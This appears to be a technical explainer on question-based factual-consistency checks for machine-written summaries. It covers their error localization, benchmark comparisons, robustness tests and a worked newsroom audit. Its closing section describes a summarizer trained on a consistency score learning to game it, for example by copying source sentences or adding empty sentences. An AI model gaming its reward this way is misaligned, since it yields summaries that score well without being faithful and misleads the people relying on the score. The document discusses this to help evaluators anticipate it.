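Hosted models can also reject a text. When Gilhuly and Shahzad tried to summarize the 6,370 BBC articles with GPT-3.5-Turbo, Microsoft's content filter rejected 388 of them, mostly articles about violent crime. It also blocked some of the checks. Summaries whose checks are blocked need another checker, and leaving them out of the results would hide how the check performs on crime news.

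### What the check costs

The amount of computation depends mostly on how many times the model processes the source. For six questions about a 10,000-word report, the model processes about 10,000 words of source text if they are all asked in one call and 60,000 if they are asked one at a time. Gilhuly and Shahzad suggest that separate calls might give more accurate answers, but they didn't test this.

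Only step 3 of the procedure above needs the source, so checking a summary of a long document can take little more compute than asking a model directly whether the summary is consistent with the source. If the source is short, though, the extra calls account for most of the compute.

Older trained models aren't necessarily faster to run. In tests by You and Guo, PlainQAFact took about 30 seconds per summary on a data-centre graphics processor, while direct grading by GPT-4o took about two seconds and cost about one cent. GPT-4o was also more accurate in their main tests, so the main reason to use the slower method is that a person can inspect its questions and answers.

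### What "QAG" means in current tools

This kind of method is called QAG, for question-answer generation, in many software tools. Confident AI, which makes the testing tool DeepEval, uses the term for closed questions written from either the original text or the summary. But questions written from the original mainly test how much of it the summary covers, so anyone using such a tool needs to find out which text its questions come from.

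DeepEval's *Summarization* metric uses yes/no questions only for its coverage score. A separate check of the summary's claims produces an "alignment" score, which measures consistency. The final score is the lower of the two. If a summary's claims are all correct but it matches the source on only two of five coverage questions, it scores 0.4 and fails at the default threshold of 0.5. The score breakdown shows that the problem is missing content.

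Ragas' *Summarization Score* is also a coverage measure. It turns key phrases from the source into questions whose correct answer, based on the source, is always yes, and counts how many can be answered correctly from the summary. Google Cloud's *Summarization automatic evaluation metrics* use questions to test whether a summary followed its instructions, and judge accuracy by checking each point in the summary separately.

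Research papers can also blur this difference. In *Leveraging Weighted Syntactic and Semantic Context Assessment Summary (wSSAS) Towards Text Categorization*, Kathuria, Mayande and colleagues (2026) call QAG a "polygraph test" for factual consistency, but they generate up to five questions from the source and look for the answers in the summary. A summary of restaurant reviews could get full marks by containing the correct answers to all five questions, even if it also included an invented case of food poisoning.

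## Using the answers to find which words are wrong

LongSumEval gives failed questions to a language model and asks it to correct the summary. This works only if the failed questions identify which words are wrong, a task called error localization. Each question tests one answer span, so in principle that span should be wrong if the source gives a different answer and correct if the question passes.

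Other researchers had already used question-based checks to find and correct errors before Kamoi and colleagues first tested this ability systematically in 2022. They found that a check can judge whole summaries well but still be poor at finding the wrong words.

### Testing the verdict on each phrase

Kamoi and colleagues tested the checks on the same two datasets they used to count wrong words outside noun phrases: CLIFF, which has CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries, and GD21, which has only XSum summaries. They counted a name or noun phrase as wrong if it included any word marked as wrong. They ignored all other words, so the checks were not penalized for missing errors that their questions could not cover.

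They compared QAFactEval and the summary-side half of QuestEval with DAE, the entailment check that judges pairs of grammatically linked words, and with a very simple word-matching program. The program marks any noun, number, adjective or pronoun in the summary as wrong if it doesn't appear in the article.

At judging whole summaries, the question-based checks beat both rivals on GD21, did about as well on CLIFF's CNN/DailyMail summaries and did worse on its XSum summaries. At judging individual phrases, they did worse than word matching on all three sets. The table gives F1 scores for finding wrong phrases. F1 here combines precision, the share of flagged phrases that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong phrases that the check flags:

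F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | GD21 (XSum) | CLIFF (CNN/DailyMail) | CLIFF (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Word matching | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Flagging every phrase | about 0.18 | about 0.04 | about 0.44 |

These scores cover only the phrases that both question-based checks tested. This helps QAFactEval, because its filter leaves about 30% of phrases untested. The last row is a rough estimate based on the share of wrong phrases in each set. QuestEval scores barely better than a program that flags every phrase.

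GD21's test set has only 46 summaries and roughly 36 wrong phrases. QAFactEval scores lower than word matching there, but the difference could be due to chance. On both parts of CLIFF, the differences are statistically significant.

Word matching did well partly because most errors in CLIFF's XSum summaries are invented details, and an invented name or number usually doesn't appear in the article. Word matching can't catch a summary that combines the article's own words wrongly, which is the more common fault in summaries by large language models. The question-based checks failed to beat this simple baseline, but that isn't a reason to use word matching today.

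The labels have faults too. The summary about the measles inquest that Cattan and colleagues discuss comes from CLIFF. Its annotators marked only the words "how he got the illness" and missed the unsupported cause of death. A check that flagged "measles" would be right, but this test would count that as a false alarm. Bad labels lower every method's score, though, so they don't easily explain why the question-based checks came last.

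### How one wrong phrase spoils the other questions

Kamoi and colleagues trace much of the problem to inherited errors. In one of their examples, the summary is "For the past 15 years, I have been collecting matchbox labels." The article is by a collector who exhibited 5,000 labels from a collection of 25,000, but it doesn't mention 15 years. A check could produce these questions:

| Phrase tested | Question | Answer from the article | Verdict |
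|---|---|---|---|
| The past 15 years | Since when have I been collecting labels? | Unanswerable | Wrong (correct verdict) |
| Matchbox labels | What have I been collecting for 15 years? | Unanswerable | Wrong (false alarm) |

The second question includes the invented 15 years. A strict QA model is right to find no answer, since the article doesn't mention anyone collecting anything for 15 years. But the check then marks "matchbox labels" as wrong, even though that phrase is correct. An editor who relied on this result might delete both phrases.

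A question generator can also add its own mistakes. In this example, it might change "I" to "they" and write "What have they collected?" A better generator would avoid that mistake, but it would still copy the 15 years, because its only input is the summary, which doesn't show that the number is invented.

As in the example of the Somerset hospital, inherited errors don't make the overall score worse at catching a bad summary, and they can even make it better. Suppose a check asks ten questions about a summary with one wrong phrase, and four of the nine questions about correct phrases repeat that phrase. If the QA model is strict and makes no other mistakes, five questions fail and the score is 0.5. Without inherited errors, only one question would fail, and the summary might pass with a score of 0.9. But inherited errors also cause the check to flag five phrases when only one is wrong.

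To see how common this is, Kamoi and colleagues counted the questions about faulty summaries that copied at least one marked word:

| | GD21 (XSum) | CLIFF (CNN/DailyMail) | CLIFF (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval: extrinsic error | 39.1% | 11.1% | 93.1% |
| QAFactEval: intrinsic error only | 48.9% | 34.2% | 6.0% |
| QuestEval: extrinsic error | 19.2% | 9.1% | 44.8% |
| QuestEval: intrinsic error only | 25.7% | 17.3% | 3.6% |

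On CLIFF's XSum summaries, 99% of QAFactEval's questions repeated an error of one kind or the other from the summary, compared with 48% of QuestEval's. QAFactEval's questions average 21 words on these summaries, compared with 14 for QuestEval's, so they copy more of the summary. CNN/DailyMail summaries have several sentences, and a question about one sentence usually doesn't repeat an error from another.

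They then looked only at correct phrases and measured how often each check passed them:

| | CLIFF (CNN/DailyMail) | CLIFF (XSum) |
|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval: question with an extrinsic error | 65.4% | 63.8% |
| QAFactEval: question with an intrinsic error only | 82.0% | 40.0% |
| QAFactEval: question with no inherited error | 92.8% | 65.4% |
| QuestEval: question with an extrinsic error | 93.9% | 30.5% |
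| QuestEval: question with an intrinsic error only | 97.3% | 50.0% |
| QuestEval: question with no inherited error | 98.7% | 56.0% |

Inherited extrinsic errors lowered QAFactEval's pass rate by 27 percentage points on CNN/DailyMail and QuestEval's by 26 on XSum. But on XSum, QAFactEval's pass rate fell only from 65.4% to 63.8%, even though nearly all the questions it generated about faulty summaries contained such an error. Its QA model may often have ignored the invented detail and answered the question. The 40.0% figure for intrinsic errors is weak evidence because it comes from at most about 25 questions.

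Inherited errors also can't fully explain the poor localization. On CLIFF's XSum summaries, both checks misjudged more than a third of correct phrases even when the question contained no inherited error. On GD21, QAFactEval misjudged 71% of such phrases and QuestEval 85%. Kamoi and colleagues had set each check's threshold to give the best F1 on separate validation summaries, and with the GD21 thresholds the checks evidently flagged most phrases, right or wrong. Much of the poor localization must come from ordinary mistakes in answering questions and comparing answers, and from thresholds that suit one set of summaries better than another.

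### Short questions and questions written by people

A shorter question copies less of the summary, so it should inherit fewer errors. But it may also be too vague for the source, like the question about heavy rain in Cambridgeshire. That summary also says, without support from the article, that the flooding happened in the early hours of Friday, so a long question can fail too:

| Question about "Cambridgeshire" | Answer from the article | Verdict |
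|---|---|---|
| Where was there heavy rain? | Norfolk and Lincolnshire | Wrong (too vague) |
| Where has heavy rain caused flash flooding? | Cambridgeshire | Correct |
| Where has heavy rain caused flash flooding in the early hours of Friday? | Unanswerable | Wrong (inherited error) |

The middle question works because it is specific enough to rule out the other counties but leaves out the invented time. Nobody could reliably choose it from the summary alone, because they would need to know which details are false.

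To test whether better questions would solve the problem, Kamoi and colleagues wrote 2,186 questions by hand for 150 CLIFF summaries. For each phrase, they wrote a short question and a long one, plus others of medium length where possible. The short question had just enough detail to identify the phrase in the summary, while the long one often included almost the whole sentence. The other parts of QAFactEval then answered the questions and compared the answers as usual.

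As expected, longer questions inherited more errors. But questions of all three lengths were no more accurate at finding wrong phrases than QAFactEval's own. Accuracy improved significantly only when Kamoi and colleagues picked the best question for each phrase with hindsight, taking the highest-scoring question if the phrase was correct and the lowest-scoring one if it was wrong.

They conclude that most phrases have an ideal question length but that no clear pattern reveals it in advance. The experiment doesn't quite establish that an ideal length exists, because choosing the best question with hindsight would improve the results even if length made no difference. If each of three questions had an independent 50% chance of giving the right verdict, at least one would do so 87.5% of the time. The failure of all three fixed lengths is stronger evidence, since it shows that having people write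 the questions isn't enough with a QA model from around 2020.

Kamoi and colleagues also argue that a better QA model can't help, because even a perfect one should call a question with an inherited error unanswerable. That is true of a model that can only answer or decline, but a current language model could reply more usefully. Asked "What have I been collecting for 15 years?", it could say "Labels, but the article doesn't mention 15 years", which would show that "labels" is correct and "15 years" is wrong. The answering step would then check every claim in the question, which is close to the alternative they recommend.

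### Whether to use an entailment check instead

They advise designers to use entailment checks, partly because long questions already work like weak entailment checks. For the sentence "The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2019", a long question with the expected answer "the FDA" is "Who approved the Ebola vaccine in 2019?" The question and expected answer together contain the whole sentence, so the question should pass only if the source supports all of it. Unlike an entailment check, this method also has to compare answers, and that comparison can go wrong.

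The same is true of long questions about "the Ebola vaccine" and "2019". With a strict QA model, all three questions test the same statement and tend to pass or fail together. This helps in judging the whole sentence but doesn't help much in finding which part is wrong. QAFactEval's results fit this account. Its accuracy fell by only about four points when Fabbri and colleagues checked just whether each question was answerable instead of comparing the answers.

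However, an entailment check on a whole sentence can't find the wrong words either. DAE can because it judges small pieces of the sentence. Its lead in the experiment also comes partly from training. Kamoi and colleagues used a version trained on human labels for other XSum summaries, and on the CNN/DailyMail summaries it scored 0.20, below word matching at 0.27. The results support checking small pieces more clearly than they support abandoning questions as a method.

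Later work by Cattan and colleagues separates the two issues. Their QASemConsistency keeps the questions but judges each question-answer pair by entailment. When a small language model rewrote the pairs as plain statements, such as "John ate something" in place of "Who ate something? John", the judging model's balanced accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.7% on CLIFF summaries and by three to four points on biographies and search answers. Some of the loss may come from mistakes in the rewriting, but there is no sign that the question form itself does harm. The weak point is therefore probably the step of answering from the source and comparing the answers.

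Entailment checks on small claims have a milder version of the same trade-off. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) examines claims taken from language models' answers. A very short claim can be ambiguous, so one about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson might match evidence about someone else with that name. Adding context prevents this but can bring in a second fact. For example, "The album was released in 2018" might become "The *compilation* album was released in 2018." If the evidence confirms the date but not that the album is a compilation, the check will reject the claim even though the date is right.

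To measure this, Gunjal and Durrett had a language model add context to claims and then write articles that supported every fact in an answer except one. They looked for cases where the original claim passed but the longer version failed. After checking these by hand, they estimated that added context could spoil localization for about 6% of claims on average, with roughly 2% for a cautious prompt and 10% for a simpler one. These rates are far below the share of QAFactEval's questions that inherited errors, though the two studies measured different things on different texts.

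Some systems combine questions with entailment. *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction* (2023) generates questions from a claim, answers them from the evidence, and turns each question and its new answer back into a statement, which becomes a possible correction. The answers can supply the right date or name, which an entailment verdict alone doesn't. But if a question repeats an error from the claim, the error can remain in the correction. If the question about matchbox labels gets the answer "labels", the proposed correction will still include the 15 years.

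### Later methods for marking wrong words

*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) still presents question answering as a way to pinpoint errors. Its method asks one question about each key fact in a machine-written text and compares the answers with the text. However, a language model answers the questions from memory instead of from a source, and the paper's main tests score only whole sentences or answers.

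The paper's own example shows that the method can flag correct words along with wrong ones. A sentence says that Argentina won the World Cup in "1978, 1986 and 2006". The method treats the three years as one fact and gets the answer "1978, 1986 and 2022", so it flags all three, although only the last is wrong.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked language models to read an article and its summary and describe each error in words, without generating questions. They built a benchmark of 1,405 summaries for this task because highlighted words can be ambiguous. If "record number of sales" is unsupported, one annotator might mark the whole phrase and another only "record". GPT-4o reliably judged whether a model's descriptions matched the human ones.

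The best of four models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached an F1 of 0.67. The four averaged 0.60 when they reasoned freely and 0.55 when they first split the summary into separate facts. Most of that gap came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Llama 3.1 did slightly better with the separate facts. The study is therefore only weak evidence that a single direct request works better than a step-by-step check, and it didn't test a check that asks and answers questions.

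The errors these models missed were most often true details that weren't in the article, such as the correct name of an asteroid. When people replaced such details with false ones, GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the replacements, so it had probably missed the originals because they matched facts from its training data.

*Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) describes the method closest to a question-based check. It hides one word of the output at a time and has a small model search the source for a matching word. If nothing matches well, the method marks the hidden word as wrong. This is like asking a fill-in-the-blank question about every word, including verbs, and it also points to the evidence. For 77% of a sample of 588 correct words, the best match was either the exact evidence or in a relevant sentence.

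The method was much better at finding invented material than contradictions. In the same sample, it missed 12 of the 71 words that had no basis in the source, but 32 of the 41 that contradicted the source. When a summary has the wrong number, the source usually has another number in a similar context, and the model may treat that number as a match.

The next table compares this method with others on the 900 test summaries in RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked unsupported passages in texts by language models. LettuceDetect is a small model trained to label each word as supported or not. The figures for GPT-5, o3 and the last two methods come from Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, who trained a small language model for this task with hints from a larger one:

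| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 24.9 | 68.4 | 36.5 |
| Yamada and Arase | 42.8 | 38.0 | 40.3 |
| LettuceDetect (large) | 60.2 | 35.5 | 44.6 |
| o3, prompted | 40.7 | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| SOPO (4 billion parameters) | 70.1 | 46.2 | 55.7 |
| RL4HS (14 billion parameters) | 64.2 | 52.3 | 57.6 |

These scores count characters rather than phrases and are multiplied by 100, so they aren't comparable with the scores in the 2022 test. Only about 3% of the characters in these summaries are wrong. GPT-5, a model from 2025, found most of them, but three quarters of the text it flagged was correct according to the labels. The trained models flagged less text, and their flags were right more often.

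Training on one collection doesn't guarantee good results on another. *SHAM-Bench* compared seven methods, none of which asks and answers questions, on six kinds of text. One model trained on RAGTruth had an F1 of 0.84 on that collection's summaries but 0.32 on summaries from FaithBench, another collection. GPT-5-mini, prompted and allowed to reason, was steadier, with 0.54 and 0.39. (*SHAM-Bench* appears to score each text separately and give full marks for leaving an accurate one unmarked, which would explain why its RAGTruth scores are higher than those in the table.)

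Low scores partly reflect disagreement about where an error begins and ends. Across all the texts in *SHAM-Bench*, GPT-5-mini marked at least part of 75% of the passages that people had labelled as wrong. Another language model, GPT-5.4, reviewed the passages GPT-5-mini had missed and attributed 64% of them to mistakes in the human labels. Nobody checked those judgements by hand, but if they are roughly right, GPT-5-mini missed only about one in ten of the real errors that people had marked.

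## Testing the check against human judgement, rival methods and deliberate edits

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues found that entailment checks worked far better than question-based checks, while Durmus and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found that question-based checks worked better. Fabbri and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how the teams set up their comparisons. The teams chose different entailment models as baselines, gave them different amounts of text at a time, and often used only one dataset.

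### Why the early comparisons disagreed

How good a question-based check looks can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Kryściński and colleagues' entailment model scored 51.5% on their test summaries, barely better than guessing. Fabbri and colleagues took a larger model trained on the same sort of data, compared each summary sentence with each article sentence, and used labelled examples to set a threshold. This version scored 89.8% on summaries from the same collection, so a question-based check that scored 70% would look poor beside it, despite easily beating the earlier model.

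Question-based checks vary just as much. On the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues labelled, their own question-based score had a correlation of 0.04 with human judgements, compared with 0.43 for entailment. When Fabbri and colleagues tested other versions of both methods on these summaries, QuestEval reached 0.45, QAFactEval 0.29 and the entailment model only 0.18. (The first pair are Spearman correlations and the rest are Pearson, but that can't account for the reversal.)

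### Results on SummaC and TRUE

SummaC, the benchmark of six labelled datasets, gave researchers a way to test both methods under the same conditions. These are balanced accuracies on its test summaries, with each method's threshold set separately for each dataset:

| | QuestEval | QAFactEval | Best entailment check | Trained combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired CNN/DailyMail sentences | 59.4 | 75.1 | 67.6 | 78.1 |
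| Maynez and colleagues' XSum summaries | 61.9 | 63.1 | 61.5 | 60.9 |
| Polytope | 73.1 | 79.8 | 77.3 | 83.7 |
| Kryściński and colleagues' summaries | 66.5 | 84.1 | 89.8 | 89.3 |
| SummEval | 68.4 | 80.9 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
| FRANK | 79.8 | 83.9 | 79.6 | 84.3 |
| Average | 68.2 | 77.8 | 75.7 | 79.5 |

QAFactEval scores about two points higher on average than the best entailment check, but the order depends on the dataset. QAFactEval leads by more than seven points on the paired sentences and trails by almost six on Kryściński and colleagues' summaries.

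The comparison also gave QAFactEval an advantage over QuestEval, because Fabbri and colleagues had chosen QAFactEval's parts based on their results on SummaC's validation summaries but ran QuestEval as released. They also changed the labels in Polytope, whose original version counted omissions and unnecessary additions as inconsistencies. Most of those summaries were copied and accurate, so the change makes sense, but it means results from different papers may not be comparable.

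The trained combination feeds QAFactEval's question scores and an entailment score into a small network that learns how to weigh them. It did best overall and was the only method whose average beat earlier work by a statistically significant margin. However, it needed labelled summaries from each dataset. When it was trained on artificial errors instead, it averaged 78.3.

*TRUE* avoided thresholds by measuring how often a random consistent text scores above a random inconsistent one, a figure called ROC AUC. It included dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrasing as well as summaries. The first column below gives its published average over nine datasets, and the second averages its results on the five that contain summaries:

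| | Nine datasets | Five summary datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model (11 billion parameters) | 81.5 | 82.7 |
| SummaC's sentence-by-sentence method | 81.4 | 80.2 |
| Q² | 80.7 | 77.9 |
| QuestEval | 71.4 | 68.0 |
| Average of the top three methods' scores | 86.0 | 84.6 |

The best methods score nearly the same overall, but on summaries Q² scores almost five points lower than the entailment model. It trails mainly on XSum. On Wang and colleagues' XSum summaries, Q² scored 70.9 and the entailment model 83.8, but on their CNN/DailyMail summaries Q² scored 83.5 to the entailment model's 82.1.

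Model size mattered about as much as method. A smaller entailment model averaged 76.8 over the nine datasets, 4.7 points below the large one. Q² also used models with 11 billion parameters in this test, so its result is weak evidence of how well the smaller version that most people could run at the time would perform.

On both benchmarks, combining question-based checks with entailment checks worked better than using either alone, which suggests that the two methods make partly different mistakes. But these results date from 2021 and 2022, and most of the summaries came from systems that are now obsolete.

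### Specialised models and direct judgement

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a small checking model of the same name and a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact. The benchmark combines ten datasets in which people judged whether a document supports each claim. The claims, mostly written by language models, come from summaries, answers by search engines and chatbots, and Wikipedia.

The model learned from artificial examples. GPT-3.5 broke a claim into single facts, and for each fact GPT-4 wrote two sentences, both of which a reader would need to confirm it. GPT-4 then wrote one document containing all the sentences and others that each left out one sentence. The full document supports the claim but the others usually don't, so the model has to check every part of the claim.

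All the methods used a fixed threshold at the midpoint of their scores, as someone without labelled examples would have to do. The first two columns give balanced accuracy, with the second averaging the four datasets of summaries:

| | All ten datasets | Four summary datasets | Cost of checking 13,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked directly | 75.3 | 73.6 | $107 |
| MiniCheck (770 million parameters) | 74.7 | 73.8 | $0.24 |
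| AlignScore (a trained checker from 2023) | 70.4 | 66.4 | $0.20 |
| SummaC's sentence-by-sentence method | 67.9 | 63.3 | $0.85 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5 | 60.9 | $1.87 |

On its own benchmark, QAFactEval had led this SummaC method by five points, but here it is slightly behind. It also trails GPT-4 and MiniCheck by about 13 points on summaries and costs roughly eight times as much to run as MiniCheck.

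The fixed threshold probably lowered QAFactEval's score. On the CNN/DailyMail summaries, where the benchmark treats a whole summary as one claim, it scored 54.3, close to guessing. One wrong answer among many rarely brings the average below the midpoint. AlignScore and the SummaC method also average over sentences, and they did no better on this dataset. But *MiniCheck* reports similar overall results when each method has its own threshold for each dataset, so the threshold can't explain the whole gap.

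QAFactEval did much better on sentences from search engines' answers, scoring 73.2, higher than all eight language models tested, including GPT-4 at 67.6. In You and Guo's small test on plain-language medical summaries, QAFactEval also beat direct grading by GPT-4o. The older method can still outperform language models on particular kinds of text, though nobody could have predicted which kinds from the average scores.

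These prices and scores date from 2024. Language models have improved greatly since then, so direct judgement should now be more accurate than GPT-4's figure suggests. A question-based check that uses a current model at every step should also beat QAFactEval. Newer comparisons such as *SHAM-Bench* don't include such a check, so they can't show whether it is now as accurate as direct judgement.

### Corrections, rewordings and empty sentences

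A score can agree with human labels even if it rewards something other than factuality, such as copying from the source. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested for this by editing summaries and recording how the scores changed.

One test used inaccurate summaries that people had corrected with as few changes as possible. A useful check should score the corrected version higher. A language model also paraphrased, shortened and otherwise reworded summaries without changing their meaning, which should leave the score about the same. Two other tests added an irrelevant sentence from the source or a phrase with no content, such as "The document discusses".

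| | Human correction | Irrelevant source sentence | Empty phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | No meaningful rise | Little effect | Not among the metrics they could inflate |
| SummaC (trained version) | No rise | Score rises | Score rises |
| UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck | Score rises | Score rises | Score rises |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked directly | Score rises | Little effect | Little effect |

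QuestEval was the only question-based metric in the study. (UniEval phrases its scoring as a yes/no question, but it doesn't generate questions from the summary.) QuestEval's steadiness isn't much of an advantage, because its scores also hardly changed when people fixed real errors. This is probably because it averages over many questions, and correcting one phrase changes the answers to only a few of them. It also gives credit for any answer to its source-side questions, right or wrong.

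The empty phrases had a large effect on the trained rivals. AlignScore gave 0.33 to an unsupported claim about when the PlayStation 4 went on sale in Britain. Adding a statement that the summary agreed with the document raised the score to 0.76. MiniCheck gave 0.98 to the fragment "The document discusses" by itself. Across all the summaries, the added phrases raised these metrics' scores by about 0.10 to 0.15, roughly as much as correcting the errors did.

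Ramprasad and Wallace also trained a simple classifier to guess whether a summary was accurate from surface features, such as how many names and word pairs it shared with the source. They counted a summary as hard if the classifier confidently got it wrong. Every method did worse on the hard summaries, and QuestEval had one of the sharpest drops in accuracy. Its scores evidently depend a good deal on the same surface features.

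The result for corrections seems to conflict with an earlier one. When Ma and colleagues had people insert single errors into accurate summaries, QuestEval gave the altered version a lower score 79% of the time. But that test counts any fall, however small. They also measured ROC AUC, which shows whether the scores separate accurate from inaccurate summaries when the summaries come from different articles:

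| | Altered version scores lower | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9% | 60.1 |
| QAFactEval | 84.0% | 71.5 |
| QuestEval | 78.6% | 62.0 |
| Q² | 65.7% | 64.2 |

BARTScore is the best at comparing two versions of one summary but is only slightly better than guessing at judging a summary by itself. Its scores vary much more between articles than they change in response to a single error. QAFactEval is clearly the best at judging a summary by itself, which is what most users need. Its ROC AUC, on which guessing gives 50, was 77.7 for wrong names and other entities from the article, but only 66.7 for wrong verbs that reused the article's material and 58.2 for wrong pronouns.

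Direct judgement by GPT-4o-mini was the most reliable method in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests, but it sometimes relied on what the model already knew. They used Wikipedia-style articles in two versions, one true and one rewritten to support a false claim. The model scored the unsupported claim higher than the supported one in only 0.2% of cases with the true article, but in about 3% with the rewritten one, where the unsupported claim was true. The gap between its average scores for supported and unsupported claims was also smaller with the rewritten articles.

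Outright reversals were therefore rare, even with this small model from 2024. They are a greater risk for fiction, disputed claims and recent news, where a source is more likely to contradict a model's training data. A question-based check has the same weakness if its answering model relies on its training data instead of the text it is given.

### Long documents and misleading averages

In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) applied similar harmless edits to summaries of science fiction stories, European Court of Human Rights judgments and computer science papers. They tested six metrics, none of which generates questions from the summary. For most of the metrics, a search step found the source passages most similar to each summary sentence. The metric then scored the sentence against each passage and kept the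 highest score.

Rewording a statement to use a negation disrupted the scores most. "The court rejected the appeal" and "The court did not accept the appeal" mean nearly the same, but a metric may give the second a much lower score. UniEval's scores fell after such edits on all three collections. AlignScore was especially unstable on legal summaries, where paraphrasing and shortening also lowered its scores.

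AlignScore's scores also depended on how much surrounding text came with each retrieved sentence. The original legal summaries averaged 0.36 with no neighbouring sentences and 0.64 with two on each side. Anyone who sets a threshold under one setting and then switches to the other will get very different verdicts on the same summaries.

Mujahid and colleagues had no human labels for these summaries, so they could show that scores were unstable but not which scores were right. Their results apply to question-based checks only by analogy. A QA model can also fail to find the right passage in a long report or misread a negation, but the study doesn't show how often either happens.

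*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) studied GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three versions of MiniCheck on an expanded version of LLM-AggreFact. It didn't test a question-based metric either, but its main warning, about averages, applies to any check.

GPT-4-turbo and the largest MiniCheck model had almost the same average balanced accuracy, about 76% and 77%. On one dataset of answers to experts' questions, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck's rates were nearly the reverse. On 5 of 14 datasets, both models flagged fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged.

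These differences distort estimates of how often a summarizer makes mistakes. On summaries of broadcast interviews, GPT-4-turbo underestimated one system's share of unsupported sentences by 12.9 percentage points. The largest underestimate of the share of summaries with at least one unsupported sentence was 29.8 points. Two smaller MiniCheck models overestimated the error rates on the same data.

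All five methods tended to miss errors in heavily copied text and to reject accurate statements that had been reworded. In the summaries that shared the most word pairs with their sources, the methods caught only about half of the unsupported claims. Question-based checks probably have a similar bias.

### Auditing a check on one's own summaries

Published averages are a poor guide to how a check will do on a new collection, and Godbole and Jia advise users to validate it by hand on their own material first. An audit could go as follows:

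1. Collect summaries of your own documents from the summarizer you plan to use. Have two people label each one as accurate or inaccurate and note the type of every error. Include both heavily copied and heavily reworded summaries.
2. Divide the summaries into two parts, keeping all summaries of the same document together. Set the threshold on one part and save the other for testing.
3. From the test part, take accurate summaries that the check passes. Make copies with one planted error each, covering names, numbers, invented details, verbs, negation, order, cause and certainty.
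4. Make other copies with harmless changes. Paraphrase some, shorten some, reword some with a negation and add an empty sentence to others.
5. For each type of error, report the catch rate, which is the share of faulty summaries that the check flags. Report the false-alarm rate, the share of accurate summaries that it flags, separately for original and reworded summaries.
6. Reread the summaries on which the check and the labels disagree, and correct any wrong labels.

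People need to review the planted errors before using them. When Ma and colleagues asked workers for a particular type of error, 16% of the edits were the wrong type. Edits meant to be harmless need the same review, because a language model's paraphrase can introduce a mistake.

The last step matters because human labels are often wrong in difficult cases. *TRUE* examined 80 examples where its three best methods all disagreed with the human label and found that 35 of the labels were mistaken, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100. Rereading only the disagreements will make the check look slightly better than it is, so it is worth rereading some agreements too.

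Suppose a newsroom labels 400 summaries as accurate or inaccurate and uses half of them to set the check's threshold. The other half, used for testing, has 140 accurate summaries and 60 inaccurate ones. The check wrongly flags 14 of the accurate ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%, and catches 48 of the inaccurate ones, or 80%. Its balanced accuracy is (90% + 80%) / 2 = 85%, which would look excellent beside published results.

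The newsroom then plants 50 errors of each of three types and counts the catches by type:

| Type of error (invented figures) | Real errors caught | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name, number or date | 36 of 40 | 46 of 50 |
| Invented detail | 12 of 14 | 44 of 50 |
| Wrong verb or negation | 0 of 6 | 2 of 50 |

The check misses nearly all wrong verbs. It caught only 2 of the 50 planted ones, so its true catch rate for them is very unlikely to be above 14%. The average barely reflects this because only 6 of the 60 real errors were wrong verbs. Six cases would also be too few to prove much, since a check that catches a third of wrong verbs would miss all six about 9% of the time.

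A new summarizer could then make the check much less useful, even if the check didn't change. If half of the summarizer's errors were wrong verbs, the check would catch 4% of those and 90% of the rest, or 47% of all errors. The newsroom could add questions whose answers are verbs, or yes/no questions about the main events, and repeat the audit with new planted errors.

Edits that don't change a summary's meaning might reveal a different fault. Suppose the check flags 3 of 50 paraphrased summaries but 16 of 50 reworded with a negation. Editors should then expect many false alarms on sentences containing "not". These counts don't measure whether the check points to the right words, which question-based checks have often failed to do. If editors will rely on the check to locate errors, an audit should separately record how often it points to the right words.

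The results also depend on the share of summaries that are inaccurate in daily use. Suppose the newsroom publishes 1,000 summaries and 5% are inaccurate, with the same mix of errors as in the audit. The check catches 40 of the 50 inaccurate summaries and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 accurate ones. Only about 30% of its flags are correct, and treating every flag as an error would give an error rate of 13.5% instead of the true 5%.

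In principle, the newsroom can correct that estimate:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With these numbers, the result is (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, which is correct. The correction works only if the catch rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, but they often change from one summarizer to another. Godbole and Jia measured the two rates on one system and applied the formula to five others, which made the estimates worse on three of four datasets.

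A threshold chosen to make the estimated error rate match the true one on labelled examples worked better. On CNN/DailyMail summaries, it reduced the average mistake in the estimate from 3.9 to 1.9 percentage points, while a threshold chosen for the highest balanced accuracy increased it to 14.8 points. Finding bad summaries and reporting how common they are therefore need separate thresholds.

### What can happen when a summarizer trains on the score

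Developers can also use a consistency score to train a summarizer, rewarding it for summaries that score well. The summarizer can then learn to exploit any weakness in the score. A question-based score would reward copying whole sentences from the source. It would also do little to discourage wrong verbs if the questions seldom tested them. If adding an empty sentence raised the score, the summarizer could learn to add one.

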